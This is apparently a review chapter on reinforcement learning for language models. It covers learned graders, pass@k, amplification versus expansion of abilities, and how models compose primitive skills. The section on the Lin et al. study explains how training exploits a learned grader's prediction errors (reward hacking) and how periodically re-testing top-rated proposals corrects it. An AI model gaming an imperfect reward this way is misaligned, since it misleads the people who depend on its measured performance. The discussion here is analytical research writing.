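In other fields, an exact check exists in principle but takes too long. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and the social sciences often lack cheap, clear, low-noise evaluators. Novikov and colleagues likewise left tasks that need manual experiments out of AlphaEvolve's scope.

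Automated laboratories can speed up some of this work. In February 2026, OpenAI described a project in which its GPT-5 model designed chemical mixtures for making proteins outside living cells, and a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks tested them. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making one test protein was 40 percent lower than the previous best. The model's weights didn't change, so it learned only from the results it could read. The method is far better suited to reactions that robots can run by the thousand than to slow experiments such as a five-year study of a heart drug.

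Another option is to have a model predict the results of experiments. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, to teach a language model to propose better training methods. Testing a proposal means training a model, and reinforcement learning would have required the results of about 25,600 proposals. They estimated that this would take 1.15 million hours of chip time and cost over 16 million dollars. Instead, they gave another language model 100 records of real experiments, had it predict how much each proposal would help, and used its predictions as the reward.

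This creates an obvious opening for reward hacking. The real average gain from the proposals is

real gain = predicted gain + prediction error,

and training raises the predicted gain without seeing the error. Even harmless random errors cause trouble. Suppose a thousand proposals are all useless, and the predictions are off by about one point each in random directions. The proposal with the highest prediction will appear to be worth more than three points.

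When Lin and colleagues never updated the grader's records, it eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. They fixed this by periodically running the proposals it rated highest and adding the measured results to its records. They chose these because overestimates do the most damage among top-rated proposals. The updates kept most of the grader's accuracy with a small fraction of the testing needed to run every proposal.

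The trained model had 27 billion parameters. On new tasks involving ordinary language models, its proposals improved the result by an average of 0.017 on the team's measure, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model from OpenAI. When GPT-6-sol could read 300 real experimental records, it averaged 0.006, but the trained model won only 52 percent of their direct comparisons. The trained model's higher average therefore seems to come more from larger gains when a proposal worked than from winning more often.

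## Whether training can reach solutions the starting model never produces

Even a perfect checker can't help a model that never produces a correct answer. An agent rewarded only for success gets no hint about what to try next from a task it never solves, just as a combination lock stays shut whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side won every game, but a model working alone on a hard problem can fail every time.

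Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning takes language models past this obstacle. Some think it mostly produces *amplification*, raising the probability of solutions the base model already finds. Others think it can also produce *expansion*, reaching solutions the base model could not practically find.

### Pass@k and coverage

*Coverage* is how much probability a model gives to correct solutions before further training. Nobody can list every correct solution and add up the probabilities, so researchers estimate coverage by sampling. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts include a success is

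1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01, this is 1 percent for one attempt, 63 percent for a hundred, and almost 100 percent for a thousand.

Training can improve a model's results when it gets few attempts per problem and worsen them when it gets many. Suppose a base model solves each of 80 test problems in 10 percent of attempts and never solves another 20. After training, it solves 60 of the 80 in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 8 problems on average and the trained model 48. With 14 attempts, the base model solves about 62 and the trained model 60. The trained model is far better for someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve 20 problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts.

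Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured such a crossing in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a model with 4 billion parameters and the 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2022 to 2025. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 29.6 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
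| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

### The evidence for amplification

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that training only amplifies what the starting model can already produce, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions already trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

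The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Coverage tended to shrink as training went on, even while accuracy on a single attempt rose.

Yue and colleagues then calculated how likely the base models were to write the trained models' solutions, and found that these solutions were already within the range of what the base models produced. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve. The researchers limited their conclusion to current methods and suggested that longer training or interaction with an environment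 might give a different result.

One objection is that the base models' lead after many attempts could come from lucky guesses. An AIME question has only a thousand possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 percent of the time. Models don't guess at random, but they can reach the right number through bad reasoning. The base model may also have more chances to get lucky because its answers vary more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues counted an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts before training and 8.0 after.

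Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on problems that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. Among the school word problems, the base model had 25 of these, and on 24 of them at least one attempt had correct reasoning throughout. The trained model also had 25, and 23 of them had such an attempt. On the AIME, the base model reasoned correctly at least once on 5 of 6 such problems, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model did so on 4 of 6. The AIME check is too small to settle much. The programming results are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and there too the base model overtook the trained model as the number of attempts grew.

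In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 29 school word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. In another small model, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the format the grader required. But after 2,000 further training steps, the share of answers that were right regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. Short training runs are therefore a poor guide to what reinforcement learning can do.

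Amplification also does more than lowering the temperature, which makes a model's most probable choices more common whether or not they are right. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a related method that favours whole solutions to which the base model assigns high probability. On a set of 500 competition problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4 percent. The method gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. Reinforcement learning uses information about which attempts were correct, which the base model's probabilities don't contain.

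The same experiments suggest that a model can become more accurate without losing coverage. The base model wrote each solution, except at the roughly 4 percent of tokens where the trained model preferred a different one. At those points, the trained model's choice was used. This recovered about 90 percent of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model alone. It also did better than the base model, but that difference could be due to chance. The method requires running both models for every token.

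### Gains and losses on individual problems

Because pass@k combines results across problems, it can stay flat or fall while a model learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolvable. The crossing curves therefore reflect a net loss and don't rule out gains on individual problems.

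*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. Training commits the model to one way of answering such a problem, and if that way is wrong, the model becomes even less likely to produce a correct solution.

Some of the movement in both directions is chance. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, it has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Even without training, a second set of 256 attempts would have a 40 percent chance of including a success. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) describes a benchmark of problems that the base model failed to solve in a realistic number of attempts, to separate expansion from amplification. Researchers using such a benchmark should compare the trained model's successes with a fresh set of attempts by the base model, because the problems were chosen for its failure on the first set.

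### Longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for expansion. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. Such training usually penalises a model for moving far from a reference copy of itself. ProRL replaces that copy with a newer one from time to time, so the model can keep changing.

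*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the ProRL model with its starting model on puzzles that involve colouring a network so that no two connected points share a colour. On the basic version, the starting model solved 14 percent with one attempt and all of them with 64. ProRL solved them all with one attempt, so training seems to have amplified an ability the starting model already had. On a version called "vertex20", the starting model solved none with one or two attempts, while ProRL solved 88 percent with one and 98 percent with two. Two attempts are too few to tell whether the starting model could solve these puzzles at all.

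*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a stronger example. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems in one family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in several stages, it solved all of them. Another set of attempts by the starting model could not plausibly have matched that result.

These results and those of Yue and colleagues can both be true. Language models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, so they can already solve many benchmark problems given hundreds of attempts, which leaves little for further training to add. An artificial puzzle that hardly appears in the training text leaves much more room for improvement.

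### Agents that use tools

Training may also be more likely to produce new solutions on tasks that require several actions. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may need one search for the director's name and another for the nationality. If it is allowed only one search, extra attempts don't help unless it already knows part of the answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues therefore used a measure called pass@(k,T) in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), where an agent gets k attempts with at most T rounds of interaction in each.

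The researchers trained two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 200 questions that each required two searches. One copy learned to imitate expert solutions, while the other was trained by reinforcement learning based on whether its own answers were right. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The models could search up to five times per attempt, except on the mathematics problems, where they could not search. The last two columns compare the reinforcement-learning model with the base model.

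| Task | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the pattern was the reverse of the one in mathematics. With one attempt, the base model scored 36.3 percent and the trained model 33.5 percent. The trained model overtook the base model at about four attempts, and its lead was largest at 64. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

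The evidence for this is thin, since six coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as five to one 22 percent of the time. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, three problems moved in each direction. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Both models trained on the same questions, but on the dependent searches the reinforcement-learning model solved nine problems that the imitation model didn't, and the imitation model solved only one that the other didn't.

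Zhai and colleagues attribute the gains to a shift in probability towards strategies the base model already used. Amplifying single steps in this way can amount to expansion on a whole task. Suppose a task takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 20 percent of the time. It completes the task about once in 3,100 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 60 percent, it completes the task about once in 13 attempts. Training has then made a task that was out of practical reach fairly easy, without teaching the agent any new step.

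*KARL* (2026), from the software company Databricks, reports larger gains for agents that search big collections of documents. One agent trained in three rounds to write reports from biomedical papers, and each report received a score instead of a pass or fail. After training, a single attempt scored about as well as the best of eight attempts by the base model, and the best of two beat the base model's best of 16.

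Another agent was trained on questions with one correct answer, excluding those that the base model got wrong in all 16 attempts. After training, the agent answered 37.2 percent of the excluded questions correctly in some but not all of 16 attempts. Some of that is probably chance. A model with a 2 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 72 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row, and a 28 percent chance of then succeeding at least once in the next 16 attempts.

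KARL's curves also stop at 16 attempts, whereas the AIME curves crossed only after 128. KARL's results are good evidence that training made the agents much more capable within an ordinary number of attempts, but they can't show that the base model would still be behind with a thousand.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved how much the starting model matters in a simplified setting. An answer has N steps with m options at each, and exactly one sequence of steps is correct. An *outcome reward* tells the learner only whether the complete answer is right. Let α be the probability that the base model produces the correct answer. To raise the success rate on such problems to 1 − ε, a suitable form of reinforcement learning needs roughly

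(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, meaning checks of an answer, if we ignore logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the information available to the model separates the right option from the wrong ones.

The term 1/α reflects the number of attempts needed to get a success that training can reinforce. If the success rate is one in a million, that takes about a million attempts. If the base model is no better than chance, α is 1/m^N, so the number of queries can grow like m^N, multiplying by m with each additional step.

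A *process reward* removes this exponential growth by indicating after each step whether the answer is right so far. The learner can then fix one step before moving on to the next. In the worst case, a term that grows only like N × m replaces the term 1/α.

For example, a lock with 20 dials and ten digits on each has 10²⁰ combinations. At a billion attempts per second, trying them all would take over 3,000 years. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is right, random guessing takes about ten tries per dial, or 200 in total.

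A pretrained model usually does much better than chance. The next table shows the average number of tries needed to find one correct 20-step answer, depending on how often the model picks the right option at each step. A try covers all 20 steps with an outcome reward but only one step with a process reward.

| Right option at each step | Whole answer right | Attempts with outcome reward | Tries with process reward |
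|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 200 |
| 50% | 1 in a million | about a million | 40 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 87 | 25 |
| 90% | 12% | 8 | 22 |

Better pretraining can therefore turn a hopeless search into an easy one, and process rewards help most when the starting model is weak.

The barrier also limits how far training can lower a model's overall error rate. Suppose a base model has a reasonable chance of success on 95 percent of problems and is no better than chance on the rest. Training with outcome rewards can make the model reliable on the 95 percent with fairly few queries, but pushing the error rate well below 5 percent may take exponentially many. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that, in the worst case, no other method that relies on the base model and outcome rewards does much better.

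They also ran a simulation with 32 types of problem and answers 128 steps long. On four types, the base model's chance of a correct answer was below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards left that chance near zero on all four, while training with process rewards raised the average across them.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It covers linear models, which learn how to weigh a fixed set of features, whereas real training also changes the features. In the worst case, success on some problems doesn't help with the others. But practising easy integrals may well make a real model better at hard ones, which raises α before the model has solved a hard one.

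Real problems also tend to have many correct solutions. If a trillion of the 10²⁰ sequences were correct, a random guesser would need about a hundred million attempts to find one, which would take a lot of compute but is possible.

The theorem assumes process rewards that are always accurate, which are hard to get. Lean can confirm that a step in a proof is legal, but a legal step may not help complete the proof. People can label steps, but this is slow and requires someone who knows a solution. A model can learn to grade steps, but its mistakes create opportunities for reward hacking. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn accurate process rewards efficiently and what happens when the feedback on answers is noisy.

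### Getting the first successes

When a model can't solve a problem on its own, a teacher can help by giving it part of a solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses many attempts to find problems just beyond what a model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on a small number of them, so that reinforcement learning has some successful attempts to learn from. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But the teacher has to know something useful about the solution, so the method helps much less with problems that nobody has solved.

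Another approach changes what training rewards. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train a model to maximise the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. A correct attempt then earns credit only if the other K − 1 attempts all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected credit for a correct one is

(1 − p)^(K − 1).

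With K = 8, this is 0.93 when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, but only 0.008 when it succeeds half the time. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes and does little to make the model more reliable on easy problems. On five mathematics benchmarks, the team's version raised average pass@256 by 5.2 percent for one model and 2.4 percent for another, compared with an earlier method with the same aim. The model still can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails.

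### "Never" and "too rare to find"

A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so it also gives every possible solution some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim that a base model "cannot" produce a solution therefore depends on how many attempts are feasible.

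In these tests, the models typically chose each token only from the most likely ones, which together made up 95 percent of the probability. A solution that requires any other token will never appear under those settings, even though the model gives that solution some probability.

When a model fails all k attempts at a problem, pass@k gives only an upper limit on its success rate. By a standard rule, that limit is about 3/k at 95 percent confidence, or about 0.3 percent after 1,024 failures and 5 percent after 64. A model with either result could still solve the problem once in ten thousand attempts.

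Rates this low can matter in training. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. For about 18 percent of the training questions, the correct answer never appeared in 128 attempts before training. Training on these questions alone produced about 83 percent of the improvement from training on the full set, because a few correct answers turned up during training and were then reinforced. If a model answers each of a thousand such questions correctly once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts at each will produce about eight correct answers. After training, one or two attempts often gave the accuracy that had taken 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, though, the untrained models could usually reach the facts that training had made easier to recall.

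If a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed a thousand times, this is strong evidence that training raised the success rate, but the base model's rate may still have been above zero. The solution may also contain no new idea, since the base model could have failed because of arithmetic slips in a familiar method.

How many attempts are practical depends on the use. Someone asking a chatbot a question wants the first answer to be right, so doubling pass@1 is valuable even if pass@1,000 falls. A system searching for a new proof can make thousands of attempts and use a proof checker to reject the failures. For that system, training that makes common solutions more reliable but loses rare ones could do more harm than good.

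## Building new skills out of ones already learned

If a commercial language model fails a problem before reinforcement learning and solves it afterward, it may have learned something new or become better at recalling a solution from a textbook in its training text. Outsiders can't tell which, because that text is too large to check and usually secret. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary benchmarks also leave little room for new skills to show.

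Several groups have avoided both difficulties by inventing small artificial worlds and generating every training example themselves, so they know which *primitive skills* (the basic operations that longer solutions combine) a model has practised and which combinations it has never seen. They can also make test problems so hard that the starting model almost never succeeds, and check every step of an answer as well as the result.

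### Merging two rules into one

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built one of the most transparent of these worlds, a made-up language with 20 letters and rules that each replace one letter with a longer string. For example, one rule might turn c into "ae" and another a into "bc". A rule can also run backwards to shorten a word. No two rules produce the same string, so each string shrinks to only one letter.

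The researchers first trained a small network from scratch on long chains of random rewrites that applied one rule at a time. In the second stage, the network received a long word and had to shrink it to the single letter they had grown it from. The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and ended in the right letter, and 0 otherwise. It didn't depend on whether the steps in between followed the rules.

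Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. At the first of five difficulty levels, a solution that applies one rule at a time just fits. At the second level it is one step too long, and each further level adds another step. To solve problems above the first level, the network needs some kind of shortcut.

Two rules reduce the word "bae" to "a" in two steps. The first replaces "ae" with "c", which gives "bc", and the second replaces "bc" with "a". After reinforcement learning, the network could merge the two rules and go from "bae" to "a" in a single step. No such step had occurred in its pretraining data. It also learned to apply two separate rules at once, for example turning "dffae" into "bc" by replacing "dff" with "b" and "ae" with "c". Because the researchers knew all the rules, a program could classify each step as a single rule, a valid shortcut or an illegal rewrite.

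Given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 test problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the two hardest. The trained model solved problems at both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts, though it had practised only on the first three. Sixteen problems per level is a small test, but the base model failed all 16,384 attempts at each of the two hardest levels, which puts its average success rate there below about 0.02 percent.

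The length limit exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since the base model might have solved more of the problems if it had room to write out every step. But the limit also makes the new skill visible, because a model can't solve the problems within it by repeating what it practised.

The network's early successes used single rules. Merged steps became more common from about the 5,000th round of training and overtook single rules around the 12,500th. By the end, most of the merged steps were ones the network had used earlier in training, so it had built up a stock of reusable methods rather than finding a new one by luck each time.

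### Why failures are useful

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method called *rejection fine-tuning*, in which the model attempts each problem several times and learns to imitate only its successful attempts. Given the same problems and reward, rejection fine-tuning worked better at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving. The gap was largest on the hardest problems.

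The model trained by imitation tried many shortcuts, but most were illegal. The reward checks only the format and the last letter, so an attempt can succeed even if it contains an illegal rewrite, and imitation then copies that rewrite along with the useful steps. Reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, so it can detect steps that occur mostly in them.

Suppose n of G attempts at a problem succeed, and a certain step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving out some technical terms, training makes the step more likely if

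k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Say two of eight attempts succeed. An illegal rewrite appears in one success and five failures, which gives 1/2 − 5/6 = −1/3, so it becomes rarer. A valid merged step appears in both successes and one failure, which gives 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, so it becomes more common. Rejection fine-tuning ignores the second fraction and reinforces both steps.

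Pretraining mattered as well. When its random chains only weakly favoured shrinking a word over expanding it, the network never reliably learned to merge rules. In one control, the researchers raised the overall share of shrinking steps to match a more successful run but scattered them, so that fewer were consecutive. This network did about as badly as one whose chains didn't favour shrinking at all. Apparently, the network had to see such steps in succession often to learn to merge them.

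In the made-up language, each merged step is a fixed string that a network could memorise. The team therefore repeated the test by having the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. One of the operations, XOR, gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, so "Y XOR Y" is always 0 and "X XOR 0" is X. A merged step goes straight from "X XOR (Y XOR Y)" to X.

The researchers replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about them. They taught it to remove one operation at a time, then applied reinforcement learning with a limit of 128 tokens. Before the reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at four increasingly hard levels, with 16 attempts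 each. Every solution used at least one merged step, and a logic check found no invalid steps.

The variable names changed from circuit to circuit, so the model must have learned the operation and not just particular strings. It also applied a closely related shortcut, from "X OR (Y XOR Y)" to X, in 7 of the 9 circuits where it would have helped, although training had never required it. But it never used the rule that "(X AND Y) OR X" equals X, which would have helped in 11 circuits. Because most logic textbooks include that rule, the model's failure to use it is weak evidence that it was building on what it had practised and not recalling textbook algebra. The failure also shows how narrow the new skill was.

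### Practising at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how hard the problems used for reinforcement learning should be. They first trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, such as counting the animals in a zoo. Each problem required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning with problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10 operations, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20. In the final test, an answer counted only if all the reasoning was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

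On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, whichever range the model had practised on. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks. On longer problems, practice with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or much too hard.

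Problems with 11 to 14 operations were at the model's *edge of competence*, meaning it usually failed them but sometimes succeeded when given many attempts. A model has little left to learn from easier problems, and it solves much harder ones too rarely to learn from them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that a model fails on its first attempt but solves when given many, and retesting the model periodically, because different problems fall at the edge as it improves.

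Some of the same benefit can come from *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model trains on worked examples near the limit of what it can solve. Dividing a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Using most of the computation for mid-training worked best on problems just past the model's limit, but on the hardest problems it was better to use most of it for reinforcement learning.

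A model also needs some familiarity with the subject. In another experiment, the pretraining data contained problems of every length set in one kind of story, but only the simplest problems, those with two operations, set in a second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally. The model failed to transfer its skills to the second kind of story when that kind made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data or less, but it learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that kind when the share was 1 percent.

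One percent of the data here is about 100 million tokens. It is unclear whether a model needs data on a subject to make up a certain share of its training data or to reach a certain amount. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, 1 percent would be 360 billion tokens, which is more than any rare subject could supply, though many subjects could supply 100 million.

### From f and g to f(g(x))

In mathematics, f(g(x)) means applying g to x and then f to the result. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that knows f and g separately can learn to combine them. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 25 functions that change strings of letters. One removes adjacent duplicates, so "aabb" becomes "ab". Another appends a reversed copy, so "ab" becomes "abba". The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model had to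 remember what each one did.

After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90 percent of new single-function problems. It solved less than 25 percent of problems with two functions and almost none with three. If composing functions were automatic, it should have solved about 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9) and 73 percent. Intermediate strings can be longer and harder to handle than the ones it practised on, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

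Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 percent on three-function problems and from 1 to 15 percent on four-function problems. Training had included neither kind of problem, and the test problems used functions that had not appeared in any of the pairs. Training a model to imitate its own successes on pairs worked much worse, as it did in the made-up language. That model solved only 15 percent of two-function problems and at most 2.6 percent of three-function problems.

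Training on pairs also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Before, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the nesting, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards, the model stopped doing this, and most of its remaining mistakes were errors in a single function. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. But on the AIME problems in the earlier experiments, the lead shrank as attempts increased.

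Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Llama had been trained on a great deal of text before this experiment, so the new training may have amplified an existing way of combining things. Nested function calls, for example, are very common in computer code. The first stage, with more than 100,000 solutions that used a single function, may also have taught the model to stop after one function, which later training undid. The network in the made-up language experiment started from random numbers, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

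The skill of combining carried over to a different task, but only for a model that knew the basics of that task. In Countdown, players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. For a model that had learned Countdown's basic operations, training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17 to 35 percent. A model that hadn't learned those operations failed completely.

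Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, reached a similar conclusion using invented biographies. Each question required the model to combine a fact it had memorised with one from a supplied text. For example, the text might name a newspaper's new editor, and the question might ask for the job of that editor's business partner. A model that learned from worked examples of such questions got 90 percent right when the chain of relationships was familiar, but only 18 percent when the chain included a relationship the model had never been asked about. Reinforcement learning worked well on all kinds of questions only if the model had first learned both to recall facts and to use new ones from a text.

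But knowing the parts is usually not enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues had models update data structures such as lists and search trees. Practice on single insertions and deletions helped little with long sequences of them, while practice on short sequences helped with both. The gap between single steps and whole tasks was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model had to combine later. On that task, the model was nearly perfect at the single steps, but its accuracy on the whole task fell almost to zero as the problems grew. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same weakness in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately mostly failed problems requiring both.

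How the parts fit together also affects difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, removed from the training data every Countdown puzzle with a solution of the form A/B + C or an extension of it. The model learned to use this form anyway. The base model could already write such expressions but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, so training mainly taught it when to use the form.

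Solutions like A/(B − C/D) stayed hard. The smallest model was right 61 percent of the time when its answer divided one number by an expression containing the other three, compared with 88 percent when it divided one pair by another. A model writes from left to right, so in the first case it has to commit to the division before it has worked out the difficult part.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) offer evidence for a more modest view in *Select and Improve*. They trained three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles: one by working forwards, one by working backwards, and one by either method at random. Working forwards suits problems that ask for a result, and working backwards suits those that ask for an unknown starting number. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the model that knew both methods solved at least 95 percent because it had learned when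 to use each. The models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60 and 50 percent. None of the models invented a new method.

These training runs lasted 500 to 1,000 steps, though, while in the made-up language merged rules overtook single ones only after about 12,500 rounds. Steps and rounds aren't directly comparable, but a short run could easily miss a change that happens late. The studies also set different standards for novelty, since merging two known rules is a smaller achievement than inventing a way of working backwards.

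### Three regimes

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the starting model can already do. Qu measures how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts, and how reliably it performs each primitive skill when told exactly what to do. A chain is only as good as its weakest link, so the score for primitive skills is that of the least reliable one. This leads to three regimes:

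- *Amplification*: the model has the primitive skills and already produces some complete solutions. Reinforcement learning makes these more common.
- *Composition-limited*: the model has the primitive skills but rarely or never puts them together correctly. Reinforcement learning can help if at least a few attempts succeed. Otherwise the model needs worked examples, partial solutions or rewards for intermediate steps.
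- *Acquisition-limited*: at least one primitive skill is missing, so the model should learn that first.

If a model solves a task but fails tests of the skills thought necessary for it, the researchers probably listed the wrong skills or tested them badly.

Qu tested this on three small models, using two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. The models learned to perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a problem that mixed the two in 9,600 attempts per model. Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the three models. They could perform both operations but had no complete solution for training to reinforce.

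The third model, Gemma, went from zero to 48 percent accuracy. According to the training records, before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. These few successes were evidently enough to start from, although the model had shown none on the test problems.

A small number of worked examples had a similar effect. After 100 examples of mixed problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6 percent of test problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 percent. After 300 examples, it solved 75 percent before reinforcement learning and 99 percent afterward.

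The results support one of Qu's two measurements much better than the other. Some models learned the second operation only from 300 mixed examples. They failed almost every test of it in isolation but sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 17 and 40 percent. The test of primitive skills had therefore missed an ability that these models had. Qu accepts that the better-supported measurement has not yet been shown to add anything to counting complete solutions.

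In the made-up language, training produced successes at the two hardest levels, where the base model had none. The model succeeded on easier problems, and the merged steps it learned there also worked on the harder ones. This does not contradict the barrier theorem, whose worst case excludes this kind of help. Qu's two unsuccessful models also lacked it, because they could solve no easier mixed problems.

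### Curricula with a little help

The teacher-guided method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* ranks problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first correct answer. It selects 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it hasn't solved in 256. The model studies a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then practises with reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The procedure runs three times, so the teacher provides only about 60 solutions.

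Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and the trained model solved 226 of these. In 38 other cases, the starting model solved a problem that the trained model did not. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such an imbalance.

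However, the starting scores are strangely low. One model, which DeepSeek had trained specifically for reasoning, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 17 percent within 256 attempts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish answers in the required form or length. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a higher pass@256 on two of the three benchmarks. The results are encouraging for small amounts of teaching, but they need repeating with models that start from their normal scores.

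### From toy worlds to full scale

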